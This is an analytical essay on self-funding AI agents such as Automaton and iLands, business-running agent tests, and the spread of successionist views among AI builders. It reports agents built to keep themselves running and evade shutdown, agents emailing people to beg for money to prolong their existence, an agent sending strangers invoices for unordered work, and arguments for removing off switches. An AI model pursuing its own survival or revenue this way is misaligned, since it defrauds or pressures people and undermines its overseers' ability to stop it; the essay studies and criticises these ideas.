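
### What enthusiasts can tell us about everyone else

The 13 interviewees are a poor guide to how common any motive is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that people tend to recommend others like themselves. All 13 work with blockchains or related technology, and five work for companies that provide decentralised computing, which gives them a commercial reason to praise it. Hu and Rong also wrote the study of Spore.fun, and one of the interviewees helped to build Spore.fun, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

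Even a random sample of 13 could easily miss a rare and dangerous motive. If one operator in twenty wanted AI to replace humanity, the chance that such a sample would include none of them is 0.95¹³, or 51%. The real chance of missing them was probably higher, since a person with such a plan has good reason not to answer a researcher's email. The study also doesn't include people who considered building these agents and decided not to, so it can't show how often the dangers put people off.

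Interviews are mainly useful for showing how a motive works. They establish that some people build unstoppable agents because they distrust human owners, and that these people can describe the risks clearly and build the agents anyway. Someone who removes an off switch is therefore not necessarily malicious or ignorant.

Hu and colleagues found that builders hadn't fully anticipated many of the problems they met, even though these builders were specialists who thought about security for a living, worked in public and had money at stake. A hobbyist who downloads a free toolkit and follows the instructions is unlikely to foresee more.

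## Agents that pay for their own existence, 2026

On 17 February 2026, a 21-year-old Canadian engineer named Sigil Wen announced on X what he described as the first AI able to pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved. He called this "the birth of superintelligent life" in the same post, which Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* reprinted. Wen named the agent Automaton and published its code through Conway Research, so anyone could start one. The name Conway comes from John Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which a few simple rules produce complicated patterns.

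The operator gives an automaton a name and a first instruction, and the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet for it. A language model then decides what to do, acts, checks the result and begins again. Each round, the agent pays for the model and the server from its wallet. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the description that accompanies the code, an agent with enough money uses the best available models. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. Close to zero, it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops. It can also rewrite parts of its own code, and if it does well it can pay for a "child" agent with a separate wallet and instruction.

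Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which stayed on in order to win games, an automaton works in order to stay on, whatever the work is.

Wen gave the agents three laws to limit how they survive. The first forbids them to harm anyone and overrides everything else, including survival. The second allows them to support themselves only through honest work that others willingly pay for. The third forbids deception and gives an agent's creator the right to inspect everything it does, but says the agent owes nothing to strangers. The agents cannot edit these laws, but they can still break them. Wen also released the code under a licence that lets anyone change it, so other people can remove the laws before starting their own agents. The laws are therefore better evidence of what Wen intended than of how all the agents built from his code will behave.

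### Wen's reasons

Wen thinks AI models are already intelligent enough to do useful work on their own but lack permission. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* summarises his argument that the internet is built on the assumption that its users are human. A model can write a working program, but it can't rent a five-dollar server to run it on, because a person has to log in and enter a card number. Automaton gets around this with x402, a payment standard from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets software pay for a service directly.

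TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes an interview Wen gave two days after the announcement. He reasons that computing power is limited and costs money, so an agent must earn revenue to last. He expects agents to outnumber people eventually, with most failing and a few doing very well, as with startups.

These are reasons to let an agent spend money, but they don't explain why it should have to cover its own costs or shut down. A company could let an agent pay bills from the company's account and keep it running as long as someone found it useful. Conway Research describes the rule as "physics" and not a punishment, but a hospital's computers also cost money, and nobody requires them to earn it. Wen chose to make an agent's continued operation depend on its bank balance, when an owner would normally decide whether to keep it running.

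He also claims that building such agents openly is safer than building them in private, because a community can then watch how they develop. Openness does help in some ways. Outsiders can check the code for faults, and users can publish their results, including embarrassing ones.

But publishing the code also increases the number of possible operators, and the unilateralist's curse makes a mistaken release more likely as that number grows. Wen can stop only his own agents. The community can also see much less than his argument requires. It can watch the code change, but any harm would come from what particular agents do. Wen said that agents with profitable methods don't advertise them, for the same reason human traders don't. His third law also requires agents to guard their reasoning and strategy against manipulation. Building the agents in public is probably safer if other people would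 otherwise build the same ones in secret, but probably not if fewer people would otherwise build them at all.

### Buterin's objections

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied on 19 February with a post that began "Bro, this is wrong", as quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

Buterin objected first to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. When someone uses an ordinary chatbot, they read each answer and ask for a better one if it is useless. An agent that runs for weeks on its own income gets feedback from people who pay it, but hardly any from people who delete its emails. Buterin thought that for now this produced "slop" instead of solving people's problems. Once AI is powerful enough to be truly dangerous, he wrote, lengthening the distance means "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human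 outcome". CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes his post at length.

Wen could answer that payment is a form of feedback, since customers pay for what they find useful. Fraud victims also pay, but Wen's second law forbids fraud, so his answer depends on whether a model still obeys that law when its money is running out.

Buterin also rejected the claim that Automaton is self-sovereign. It runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought the label taught people to ignore the companies they were relying on. Finally, he argued that AI will advance exponentially whatever anyone does, so the task is to choose its direction and not to speed it up. He had described the direction he wanted in January 2025, when he contrasted "independent self-replicating intelligent life" with "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning AI that makes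 people more capable.

Two of Buterin's objections are that Automaton depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it could do something irreversible. These are compatible because the first is about Automaton now, when those companies can cut it off and it can hardly do anything irreversible, while the second is about what its builders hope it will become. Wen could not satisfy Buterin by finding more independent suppliers, because that would make the agent more dangerous, and the two disagree about whether a sovereign agent is desirable in the first place.

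### What an automaton still depends on

An agent with its own wallet still needs a computer and a model, which other people own. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an anonymous post, compares Automaton to a robot whose body anyone can copy but whose vital organs belong to a company. The agent's code is public, but it relies on Conway Cloud, a closed-source service that rents it servers, passes its requests to a language model and keeps its accounts. Conway Research's description confirms that automatons run on this service and use it to buy access to commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

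If Conway closed the service, or the model companies refused its requests, the agents would stop even if they still had money. An operator could adapt the code to use other suppliers, but would then depend on those. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* likewise concludes that giving an agent a wallet does not decentralise the model behind it. The agents don't fully control their money either, because they pay in stablecoins (cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar), and the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze their funds.

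Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed how AI and cryptocurrency have been combined in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. They list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers, but say it is an open research problem which of these threats are realistic. They also find that meaningful integration of the two technologies is still at a very early stage, and that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". That description also fitted Automaton well when Wen announced it.

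The agents depended on Wen's money too. In the interview, he said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Conway Research also provides a command for creators to add funds. An automaton that earns nothing can therefore run for as long as someone keeps funding it, so an agent that is still running isn't necessarily earning anything.

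Most people who start an automaton are therefore at the second step of Hugh's story. They know the agent is built to keep itself going, but somebody can still cancel the card.

### Four properties, four levels

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, which Wenjie Qu and three colleagues published in April 2026, gives a way to measure how far such an agent has got. A self-sovereign agent in their sense has four properties:

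- **Operational independence:** it works without a person overseeing it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money to keep running, with no fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods when circumstances change.

An agent acquires these properties in stages, and each level includes the ones below it.

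| Level | What the agent can do | Who or what can still end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor, by closing the program |
| 2 | Earn at least what it costs to run | The company hosting it, however much money the agent has |
| 3 | Pay for copies of itself | Shutdowns, if they outpace new copies |
| 4 | Adjust its methods and code as rules and markets change | No single organisation |

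Automaton has features from every row, since its code includes a wallet, a way to create child agents and a way to edit itself. But an agent reaches Level 2 only when it covers its costs. An agent that can copy itself but has no income is still at Level 1, because its copies also need a sponsor.

Qu and colleagues write the condition for Level 2 as

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

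The left side is the revenue an agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side is the agent's total spending over the same period on its language model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work that fails and has to be redone.

They mention a system that costs about $1 an hour to run and an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent with that running cost and income would spend $168 for the 168 hours in a week and have $32 left before other costs. If a fifth of its work failed and had to be repeated, that would cost another $33.60, and the agent would lose $1.60.

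The company MiniMax reported the hourly cost for its M2.5 model under certain configurations, while the $200 comes from one person's LinkedIn post about a separate blogging agent. Nobody has shown that M2.5 could have earned that money, or what the blogging agent cost to run. The calculation shows that an agent's income and running costs can be of similar size, which is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it doesn't describe a business that existed.

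An agent that meets the condition on average can still fail, because it stops when its wallet is empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent costs $168 a week to run and has a one-in-four chance each week of winning a job worth $800. It earns $200 a week on average, so it meets the condition. But if it starts with two weeks' money, it has a 56% chance of running out before its first job. With eight weeks' money, the chance is 10%. So even an agent with a sound business may need a patient sponsor at first.

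### Why a builder might let go

Qu and colleagues argue that profit gives developers a reason to make an agent more independent, even though an agent they can't control might stop making money for them. They say the platforms a deployed agent uses are often the greater danger, since a platform can suspend its account, limit its requests or change the rules. An agent that doesn't depend on any one platform is harder to disrupt and should earn more over time.

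This is a good argument for making an agent independent of platforms, but not of its developer. A profit-seeking developer can spread an agent over several suppliers, so that no single supplier can shut it down, and still keep the power to stop it.

The paper's account of who gets the money supports this. In one arrangement, an agent and its copies share a wallet with the developer, who collects the profits and can stop the agents from growing by withdrawing the funds. In another, each copy has a private wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. In a third, each copy keeps everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear sooner because they pay the developer. Only the first lets the developer control the agents' funds, so greed could lead a developer to choose the second and let the agents run independently, but it gives nobody a reason to choose the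 third.

For that, Qu and colleagues suggest other motives. Some developers may release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, and the paper compares them with the people who started Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free software project without seeking a profit. Bitcoin is the closest comparison, because it kept running after its pseudonymous inventor disappeared. But Bitcoin follows fixed rules that thousands of people choose to keep running on their computers, and it doesn't look for new ways to earn money when the old ones fail.

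They also mention ideology and malice when arguing that the law won't deter everyone, particularly if a release is cheap. They say little about what the ideology might be. Belief in successionism would qualify, and so would the distrust of human owners that Hu and colleagues found among people who build decentralised agents. All four motives are plausible, but the paper analyses what could happen and doesn't survey builders, so it doesn't show how common any of them is.

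### Whether any agent has paid its own way

Wen's website stated in February that the first automaton was already "earning", according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*. In the interview that week, he was vague about which agents were making money and how. Blockchain payments are public, so Wen could have shown that at least one agent was covering its costs, though this might have exposed a profitable method that the agent had reason to keep secret.

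The most detailed account of an automaton's finances is *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, in which vmxd describes a user's report of running an agent for 14 days. vmxd doesn't name the project but repeats a pitch that matches Automaton's almost word for word. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on its language model and earned nothing. Its goals had names like "Create live proposal batch #265", and vmxd found that it was writing proposals nobody had asked for and compiling lists of imaginary prospects. The problem was a lack of customers rather than high costs, since the agent cost only about 12 cents an hour, far less than the $1 in the example above. vmxd thought the code was well made, and concluded that a wallet solves the easy half of the problem, spending.

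samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* gives the accounts of another agent, which did find a customer. On a budget of $30 a day, it earned $50 in the second week by building a bot for a client, and nothing after that. These figures have an advantage over the $32 surplus, because cost and income come from the same system. But this is one self-published log, and people whose agents did better may not have reported it.

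Controlled tests avoid that problem because the testers report every run. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a small, working phone app for 24 hours. It gained five users, brought in no new revenue and lost $447. The company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Together they earned nothing from customers, spent about $360 and used about $2,800 more in computing. The computing comes to roughly $5.50 an hour for each model, so $1 an hour looks optimistic for an agent that uses the best models.

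*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the most recent test, which used stronger models. The research company Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each at the end of November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, and had to sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses of $18 to $503, totalling $2,742, and 12 sales. Claude's businesses made 11 of those sales and lost about $203 each. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first because it spent little and lost only $89 per business.

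The tests show that a capable model with a bank account doesn't quickly become self-funding. But three days is too short to tell whether these models would fail over a year, since most human founders would also be losing money by then.

Astra's first place also shows that an agent with no good way to earn money best protects its balance by doing very little. Most of Bottleneck Labs' agents also chose to sleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. An agent that only wanted to last as long as possible might do the same, which would make it harmless but not self-sustaining, since even an idle server costs rent.

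### Ninety thousand agents looking for work

The largest trial of the idea so far is iLands, a platform that the entrepreneur Kaixin Tang launched in July 2026. Users create agents there for free, and the agents have to earn "tokens" to pay for their computing, at about 1,000 tokens to the dollar. At least six of the agents contacted the journalist Smith (2026) in two days. Smith shared a post in which Tang said that more than 27,000 agents were spending an average of 230 tokens a day each, and that only 173 had run out and gone into "Deep Rest", from which they can recover.

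The apparent success rate is above 99%, but many of the agents may not have had time to go broke. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, which last 13 to 43 days at 230 a day. Tang also wrote that the company was covering much of the cost, so the agents that stayed solvent weren't covering their full costs. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* reported that there were more than 89,000 agents by early October. It mentions one called Wren, which offered a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75. Wren's log for 29 September recorded that it had resources for five more days and had not yet earned anything.

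Many agents looked for income by email. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes them as doing useless tasks and then begging for money. *Искусственный интеллект научился попрошайничать* (2026), a Russian report, describes an agent called Yun that wrote to the technology site Futurism about two weeks of trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received about 30 messages in a few days from agents that wanted to discuss AI consciousness or find paid work to prolong their existence. Tang apologised but said a review had found no instructions from the platform and no people orchestrating the emails.

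If Tang is right, nobody had to tell the agents to plead. A language model trained on human writing will have seen many appeals for help, and its situation on iLands resembles those in which people write them. Like Truth Terminal's requests not to be deleted, such emails may still persuade people. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026), by a Croatian journalist who created her own agent, mentions users who ask friends to sign up with a code that keeps the users' agents active for longer. She tried this, but her friends and brother ignored her. The agents also economise, often by choosing a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that their tokens last longer.

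Spore.fun's first agent held far more money in 2025 than its computing cost, but the money came from speculators who bought its token, and its developers kept helping it. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and that this is partly because earning a living is hard. They reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that falling costs will make this easier. But falling costs help competitors just as much. If anyone can run an agent that writes product descriptions for a dollar each, their price will fall towards a dollar, leaving the agent almost no profit. An agent would need some advantage that others couldn't easily copy, such as a reputation or a loyal customer.

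Money currently seems a bigger obstacle than copying, since researchers have already reported experiments in which AI agents set up working copies of themselves on other computers.

An agent that has to earn money may find dishonest work more easily than honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue could drift into fraud or spam if these paid better, even if its developer never intended it. In Bottleneck Labs' test, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". The company halted the run and cancelled the invoices as soon as it saw complaints. The agent had been instructed to make money, but nobody had told it that it would stop existing if it failed, and the people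 watching it could switch it off.

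## Who holds these views and whether they affect what is built

A handful of well-known people have argued for an AI successor, but it is much harder to tell how many others agree. No survey of AI researchers seems to have asked directly whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The nearest large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked how likely a disaster was. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another limited this to the next 100 years, and a third was about humans failing to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

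These forecasts don't measure how anyone feels about the outcome. Two researchers might both answer 10%, one with dread and the other without minding much. A successionist could even give a low number if they expect people to hand over power willingly and don't count that as disempowerment.

People who discuss AI online sometimes repeat that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept being supplanted. A reader gave this figure without a source in a comment beneath *Should The Future Be Human?*, and it doesn't seem to come from a survey. It may have started as somebody's impression from private conversations. It is also easy to confuse with the survey's medians, which are probabilities of a disaster rather than shares of developers.

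A direct survey would have trouble measuring such a rare opinion. If 2% of researchers would accept replacement, and 3% of the others ticked the same box by mistake or as a joke, the survey would show about 5%, more than twice the true figure. Answers would also depend heavily on the wording, because someone might be content for humanity to dwindle over centuries while its AI successors flourished, but be appalled by an AI that killed everyone next year.

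Evidence about the public's views is also limited. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a survey on whether people think AI can be sentient, how much moral concern they feel for it and how threatening they find it. Moral concern doesn't show whether people would accept being replaced, because a person can want a sentient AI to be treated well and still refuse to make way for it. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, puts the number of people who don't want superintelligence to take over at approximately 8.3 billion out of 8.3 billion. That figure is rhetorical, though most people probably do oppose a takeover. De Garis's audiences split almost evenly, but they had chosen to attend a talk on artificial brains.

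The views of famous researchers are poor evidence of what the field as a whole believes. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the organisers of a survey of AI researchers complaining that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views. Their results also suggest that the field should not be treated as a single group. People working in the AI industry were somewhat more willing than the British public to let companies train models on any publicly available data (25% against 20%), while academics who study AI agreed with the public.

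### What podcast guests disagree about

Public arguments give some indirect evidence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. It separated each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated. This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The study then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker to find the premises on which the two speakers disagreed. One of the questions in its supplement is whether AI would be humanity's protector or its successor.

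Only 11% of the underlying disagreements between these pairs were about values, while about two-thirds were about what will happen or what causes what. If many of the optimists were successionists, the pairs should often disagree about values, since one speaker would regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe and the other wouldn't. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a failure. Ten speakers were optimistic because they saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, rather than because they would welcome being replaced by it.

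The 11% is a share of disagreements, not of people. The method could also miss a successionist who kept quiet. Speakers left about 42% of their value premises unstated, and the models filled these in by assuming that each argument made sense. If a guest never mentioned whether extinction would be bad, the models would naturally fill in that it would be. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, so the models rarely made things up, but the reviewers couldn't tell what a guest privately thought either. Still, the study makes it unlikely that a hidden wish for replacement explains most public optimism about AI.

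### Few believers or a growing movement

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and frequent critic of the technology industry, told the Wall Street Journal that the people who hold these views are a small group in positions of great influence (Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes another interview, in which Lanier said he meets many people working in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". He added that some of them don't want a "bio baby" because it might make them feel attached to the biological world.

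Lanier could have met many people who hold this view even if few people in AI do. If he knows a thousand people in the field and 5% of them hold it, he has met fifty, which would feel like a lot. His evidence is what people have told him, and he has been in the field long enough to hear things they wouldn't say in public. But he hasn't named them or described their jobs, so nobody else can check how influential they are.

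Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her main evidence is the guest list of the New York symposium, but attending did not imply agreement. Brad Carson openly disagreed with most of the other guests, and Samuel herself attended to write a critical article. She also found that some guests wanted to enhance humans while others wanted descendants who would no longer be human, and that not all the guests accepted the successionist label.

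Samuel also argues that successionists are gaining political power. She points out that several wealthy technologists want to escape democratic governments by founding space colonies or self-governing "startup cities", and that one of Verdon's investors, Balaji Srinivasan, promotes such projects. This is good evidence that people near the movement have money and political ambitions. It is much weaker evidence that successionism itself is gaining power, because someone can want to live in a self-governing city without wanting machines to replace humanity.

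Lanier is mostly talking about how many people hold these views and Samuel about how much influence they have, so both could be right. In a June 2026 interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun gave a reason why a small number might be enough: so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may influence decisions affecting all of civilisation. She also found it troubling that prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control.

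Samuel's and Lanier's encounters with believers are useful evidence, but later writers have repeated their impressions, which makes the evidence of a trend look larger than it is. Chin and colleagues cited Samuel's article when they wrote that successionist ideas had "gradually gained momentum". Torres called the wish to replace people with AI "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley and immediately quoted Lanier.

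### Relief from the discomfort of building

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a reason to expect such beliefs to spread among AI builders whether or not they are true. Most people who work on AI have heard the arguments that it could end badly, yet they keep making it more capable. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good. Builders may also be sad that AI will make human achievements obsolete, afraid of extinction, and anxious to be on the winning side of history. They have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this technology might kill them.

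Successionism removes all of this discomfort. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the person building it is a hero, and the end of humanity is a happy ending. Kulveit thinks such a belief can form without anyone designing it. People recombine existing ideas, such as Moravec's mind children, the campaign against speciesism and the notion that progress is inevitable, and repeat the combinations that make them feel better. He adds that chatbots may now contribute, since those that claim to be conscious can win sympathy and resources from their users, as Truth Terminal did.

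People building AI can also feel better by deciding that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build it first. Kulveit considers successionism a less common solution than these.

Kulveit supports his account with quotations from advocates, but he has no data on when or why any of them adopted their views. He says the discomfort is strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI, and that it grows as such AI gets nearer. If he is right, successionism should be more common in the leading laboratories than among similar programmers elsewhere, and it should have become more common in recent years. If a good survey found no difference, that would be strong evidence against his account.

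Suppose that 2% of programmers in general and 6% of laboratory staff accept humanity's replacement. That difference wouldn't prove Kulveit right. His account requires many of the staff who accept it to have changed their minds after they started, but people who already accepted it might just be three times as likely to take the job. To tell which happened, someone would have to ask the same people before they joined a laboratory and again a few years later.

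Some of the best-known cases don't fit Kulveit's explanation very well. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when no AI was close to being able to replace anybody. Shiller is a philosopher and Faggella runs a market research firm, so neither needed an excuse for building dangerous machines. De Garis built artificial brains and wanted artilects, but he still had nightmares about them, so his Cosmism can't have brought him much relief. Kulveit could fairly reply that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not where it came from. But then the evidence has to come from ordinary laboratory staff, and hardly anything is known about what they think.

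A reader of the essay objected that someone could write a very similar one about AI safety, since people who fear AI have emotional needs too, and it is flattering to believe you are helping to save the world. The reader also thought it bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of pessimism, and agreed that it would have been better to use several ideologies as examples.

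The objection is right that a belief can be both comforting and true. Kulveit answers successionism directly only in an appendix. His best point there is that advocates defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then rely on the much bolder claim that the kind we are likely to get if nobody prevents it would be good. That criticism holds whatever the advocates' motives are.

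### Wanting to become digital

The number of successionists also depends on whom the word covers. As Torres points out, counting only people who want separate AIs to take over leaves out those who hope to become digital posthumans themselves. Torres thinks biological humans would disappear just as surely in either case.

Torres cites Sam Altman as an example. In a 2017 essay called "The Merge", Altman wrote that people could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He hoped for a merger because he saw it as the way to survive. He had also signed up with Nectome, a startup that proposed to preserve people's brains in the hope of uploading them later. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, who has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", while warning that they carry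 risks.

Neither man has said that people who prefer to stay biological should die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei probably never would say so publicly. Torres's case against the two men depends on a prediction that once posthumans controlled everything, ordinary people wouldn't last long, because they would be useless to posthumans and would take up valuable resources. Torres calls the hope that both could live side by side the "coexistence view" and considers it totally implausible.

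Someone who expects humans and AIs to coexist may be wrong about the future, but that is different from wanting extinction. Torres counts many people as "pro-extinctionists" partly by combining their hopes with Torres's own forecast. The group includes Scott Alexander, who recently wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave us in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But Alexander hopes for a future in which AIs live alongside people, and he has defended humanity's right to resist replacement.

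Torres's objection is still useful for anyone writing a survey. A question about AI taking over would miss the biologist at the New York symposium who hoped for a merger, even though it would hardly matter to the people left behind whether their replacements had once been human.

The investor Peter Thiel doesn't belong in either group. In a June 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and he said the question had many others implicit in it. When Douthat asked more simply whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but he didn't want to be uploaded, because "I'd rather have my body" than a program that simulates him.

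Thiel's long pause is weak evidence that he wants humanity to go extinct, particularly since he wants to live forever. He may have been wondering whether immortal people with redesigned bodies would still count as the human race. He could easily want the human race to survive if it includes them, but he may not much mind its ending if it doesn't.

### Musk and the biological bootloader

For years, Elon Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main operating system. At first he treated the idea as something to fear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, by Ginevra Davis, who spoke at Faggella's San Francisco symposium, begins with an August 2014 tweet in which Musk hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the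 stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Many people took this to mean that Musk now wanted machines to replace us. Torres collected several reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball, who works at Musk's rival OpenAI, summarised him as claiming that we are building a successor species, and noted that Musk had also suggested AI models might deserve moral consideration.

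Musk may have meant the milder claim that launching superintelligence into space would be a fine achievement for humanity, which could go on living afterwards. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the post as a new version of his old warning and adds that he was still expressing concern about AI safety.

Musk's earlier remarks that year don't settle the matter, because commentators interpreted them differently. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, he said that humans would soon have only about 1% of all intelligence and couldn't expect to stay in charge. Shapira, in *Elon Musk's Insane Plan for Surviving AI Takeover*, took him to be planning AI rulers that would naturally help humanity flourish, and criticised the plan as flimsy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon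 Musk*, concluded from the same interview that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. thezvi also warned that Musk often says things he knows to be false.

The two readings of the October post differ on whether Musk would call it a success if superintelligence filled the galaxy and no humans were left. Someone who cares about human survival would say no, but the post by itself is consistent with either answer. It does show a change of attitude, since in 2014 Musk hoped that humanity would be more than a bootloader, and in 2026 he described how a bootloader could succeed.

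Musk gives other reasons for building AI. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he told The Economist there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI contributing to human extinction. He expected people to lose meaningful control within about ten years, and concluded that since nobody can realistically stop the technology, it is better to keep building and hope for abundance. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he told employees of Cursor, a programming company he had just bought, that because humans won't be able to control AI, his company had to build technology that could do so before its rivals did. Even someone who dreads humanity's replacement can make this familiar argument that someone worse will otherwise build the technology first.

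### From belief to action

In the cases discussed so far, nobody has documented that someone released or designed an AI system because they wanted AI to replace humanity. ChaosGPT's instructions were a stunt, and the people behind Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton gave other reasons, as did the builders whom Hu and colleagues interviewed. Lanier and Samuel describe what people believe, but neither connects a particular belief to a particular system.

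Larry Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind, but the purchase is weak evidence that his successionist views affected what was built. Google had obvious commercial reasons to buy a leading AI laboratory, and any of Page's competitors might have done so without sharing his philosophy. The effect of Page's views on Musk is better documented. Musk opposed successionism, and if he is right that his quarrel with Page helped bring about OpenAI, that is the clearest influence successionism has had on what got built.

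Verdon's views are more directly connected to what gets built, since his company aims to make very efficient computers for AI. His belief in speeding up the growth of intelligence may well explain why he chose this work, but it explains little about the computers themselves. They would be just as useful to someone who wanted AI to remain a tool, and investors can profit from them without sharing his belief.

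Belief might also affect what builders neglect. thezvi reported in early 2026 that xAI's former safety team had left and that Musk dismissed such teams as a way of reassuring outsiders, insisting that safety was everyone's job. A founder who didn't mind AI succeeding humans might behave like this, but so might one who was losing a race. Știrile ProTV reports that Musk admitted his company's Grok model was far behind its competitors. Internal messages, or testimony from people who heard the decision being made, would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

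Some successionist arguments have consequences for design. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Sutton asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. A developer who took the comparison seriously would have a reason to leave out the off switch, and so to release a self-preserving AI on purpose. But Sutton was making an argument to a journalist, and there is no sign that any developer has removed an off switch because of it.

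People have acted on related beliefs in other ways. Chin and colleagues mention Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to start a religion that would worship a god based on AI. Lanier's acquaintances say they are giving up having children. These are serious commitments, so the belief is sometimes more than talk, but neither involves releasing an unstoppable agent on the internet.

The lack of a documented case of these views affecting what is built is only moderately reassuring. Samuel's hosts knew their views were taboo, so an engineer who made a technical choice because of such views would probably give colleagues a different reason. Most of the evidence also comes from journalists and critics who were looking for what people believe, and few people outside the companies are in a position to check whether those beliefs influence technical decisions.

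Even if wanting AI to replace humanity strongly affected what operators release, the effect could be hard to notice among releases made for ordinary reasons. Suppose that 5% of operators hold this view, and that 10% of them would release an agent nobody can stop, compared with 2% of other operators. Those who hold the view would be five times as likely to release such an agent, but they would account for only about a fifth of these releases. The rest would come from people who wanted money, attention or a treasurer that couldn't steal.

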